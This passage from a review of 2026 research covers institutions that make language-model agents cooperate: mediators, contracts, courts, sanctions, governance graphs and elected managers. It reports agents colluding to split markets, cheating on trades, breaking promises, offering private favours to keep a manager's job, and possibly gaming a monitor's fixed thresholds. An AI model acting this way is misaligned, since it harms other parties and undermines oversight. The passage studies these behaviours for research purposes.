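The last column comes from a calculation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others. This process removed what little cooperation there was when the models had no arrangement to rely on, but when they had a mediator, a contract or repeated play, it removed the models that used the arrangement badly.

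Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among players who care only about their own points, although universal defection is also possible. The large differences therefore come from how the models behaved. With reputation, they defected against recent defectors 80 to 100 percent of the time, but they also cooperated less with recent cooperators than with strangers with no record.

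This is a problem for strategies like shunning, because a shunner needs to know whether a partner refused help to a defector or to a cooperator. The models did worse with the fuller records, which supplied this information. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models may handle long histories poorly.

The success of mediators and contracts also depends on a program that carries them out perfectly. Agents in these games give up none of their payoff to enforce them, so there is no second-order free riding. On a real platform, someone would have to run that program, and users would have to trust it.

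### A market with hostile agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar arrangements in a more complicated setting. Eighteen agents run by DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They bartered with their neighbours for 200 rounds, and an agent could agree to a trade, take the other side's goods and not deliver its own. Four hostile agents that always cheated joined at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight more at round 151.

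Apart from the mediator and contracts, they tried the following arrangements:

- **Costly sanctions:** an agent could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another.
- **Court:** an agent paid 1 point to file a complaint. A guilty defendant lost 5 points and the victim received 3, while an invalid complaint cost the accuser a further 2.
- **Governance:** a program warned, fined and then suspended agents that cheated often or traded too little.
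- **Rewiring:** agents could cut links to cheats and ask for new partners.
- **Reputation:** everyone could see a score based on each agent's past trades.

The table gives the points an average honest agent earned:

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no hostile agents | Rounds 151–200, 16 hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
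| Governance | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator completed a trade on the agreed terms if both sides used it, so neither could cheat. It charged nothing and required one extra action. Contracts did much worse than in CoopEval, probably because agents had to negotiate a new one for each trade. With contracts, agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only exchange messages, and they broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due.

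Second-order free riding cannot fully explain why costly sanctions came last, although Ng and Shen attribute the result to it. If agents had simply left the sanctioning to others, they would have earned about as much as agents without sanctions. Instead they earned 41 percent less in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile agent arrived. Heavy or misdirected punishment would better explain the loss, since each sanction destroys 4 points.

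The court has a clearer incentive problem, because a victim gains 2 points from a successful complaint but loses 3 from an invalid one. Filing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeds 60 percent. A witness who was not the victim has even less reason to file.

Each arrangement ran only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. When Ng and Shen later attacked the mediator with hostile agents run by language models, the most sophisticated attack lowered honest agents' earnings by 13 percent, but the most naive one raised them by 14 percent. The low scores of sanctions and the court are less likely to be due to chance.

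### Governance graphs with escalating penalties

A governance graph is a public list of the states an agent can be in, the evidence that moves it between states, and the penalty for each state. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used one to stop two companies, each run by a language model, from colluding. The companies repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and could raise their profits by splitting the products between them.

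A program with fixed thresholds looked for signs of collusion and moved offenders up a ladder:

1. A warning carried no fine.
2. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, rising with repeated violations.
3. Suspension stopped a company from producing for several rounds.

Companies could work their way back. Two rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit, which lowered the fine by one level, and warnings and suspensions expired with time. The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions and rated collusion from 0 to 4:

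| | No rules | Ban on collusion in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (rating 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference, while the graph lowered the average rating for all six combinations of models. Most of the enforcement was mild, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The program rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough.

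One weakness of the result is that the program detected collusion partly through market concentration and specialisation, and the rating used the same two measures. A company that learned to stay below the thresholds while colluding in some other way would have received a good rating. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. The lower profits do not prove that collusion fell, because fines also reduced profits.

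### The case for designed institutions and the risk of a central enforcer

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, argues from such problems that researchers should test models together with the rules that govern them. Agents that behave well alone can still exhaust a shared resource or start a cascade of punishment. The paper recommends institutions that make sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, rather than more punishment. It also recommends experiments that vary how agents enforce rules and repair damage.

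In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) makes a similar case and proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions. His principles include accountable authority, openness to criticism and human direction. The failed ban on collusion supports both papers, since instructions alone did not change the agents' incentives. But rules may have limits. Ng and Shen cite a 2026 proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts cannot cover every situation, no mechanism fully closes the gap between selfish play and the best outcome for the group. Agents that care about the group's welfare can close it.

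The main objection to a central enforcer is that everyone then depends on it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, for example, describe a dishonest host that convicted the innocent and protected its own agents. The enforcer can also be a player with its own interests.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied a public goods game in which one of five agents, the manager, could fine or reward the others but had to pay the full cost from its own earnings. With a manager, the share of Grok agents that contributed anything still rose from 16 to 100 percent. Qwen agents went from never contributing to contributing 56 to 76 percent of the time, but kept breaking their promises.

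A salary can compensate the manager, but when the job paid 5 tokens a round, five of the six models offered private favours to win or keep it, compared with two when it was unpaid. Elections did little to control this. Groups running on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 8.3 percent of theirs. Seyedin and colleagues do not show that every incumbent deserved to lose, but elections that almost never remove a manager are a weak check on bad enforcement.

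### Who decides, who pays and who can refuse

The options differ in how much power they give to individual members and how they deal with mistakes:

| Option | Who chooses the norm | Who pays | Who can abstain | How to reverse an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding help | Members, through shared ideas of good standing | The excluded member; all who monitor | Anyone, at the risk of losing help | Help someone later; in the model, non-contributors cannot recover |
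| Rewarding enforcers | Whoever gives the rewards | Whoever gives the rewards | Anyone | Withdraw the reward; the victim gets nothing back |
| Copying the majority while groups compete | The majority, then the most successful groups | Each punisher, a little | Anyone, though few do | Wait for the majority to change |
| Punishment fund | Not specified in the model | All who pay in, even without offenders | Anyone who leaves the game | No procedure in the model |
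| Elected manager | The manager, subject to elections | The manager, or everyone through a salary | Nobody in the group | A later reward or a new manager |
| Mediator | Participants, by vote | Whoever runs the program | Anyone, for each decision | Choose another design for later decisions |
| Contract | The parties who sign | Whoever breaks it; whoever enforces it | Anyone, before signing | Agree a new contract |
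| Governance graph | The designer | Offenders; whoever runs the program | Nobody in the market | Credits and expiry dates; no appeal |

The freedom to abstain can protect members or undermine enforcement, depending on what they abstain from. An agent that distrusts a mediator can trade directly without harming anyone. But if members can refuse to pay into a punishment fund while still enjoying its protection, the fund fails. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, players can leave the whole venture, but those who stay must pay. This limits free riding and gives members a way out of a bad institution. Agents would lose that way out on a platform they depend on too heavily to leave.

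Handling mistakes is the least developed part of these designs. A company that the governance graph fines wrongly can earn credits towards smaller fines, but it cannot contest the finding. The system records the evidence behind every penalty in a log that nobody can alter. An operator could let an independent reviewer use that log to cancel a mistaken fine and return the money, instead of making an innocent company earn credits.
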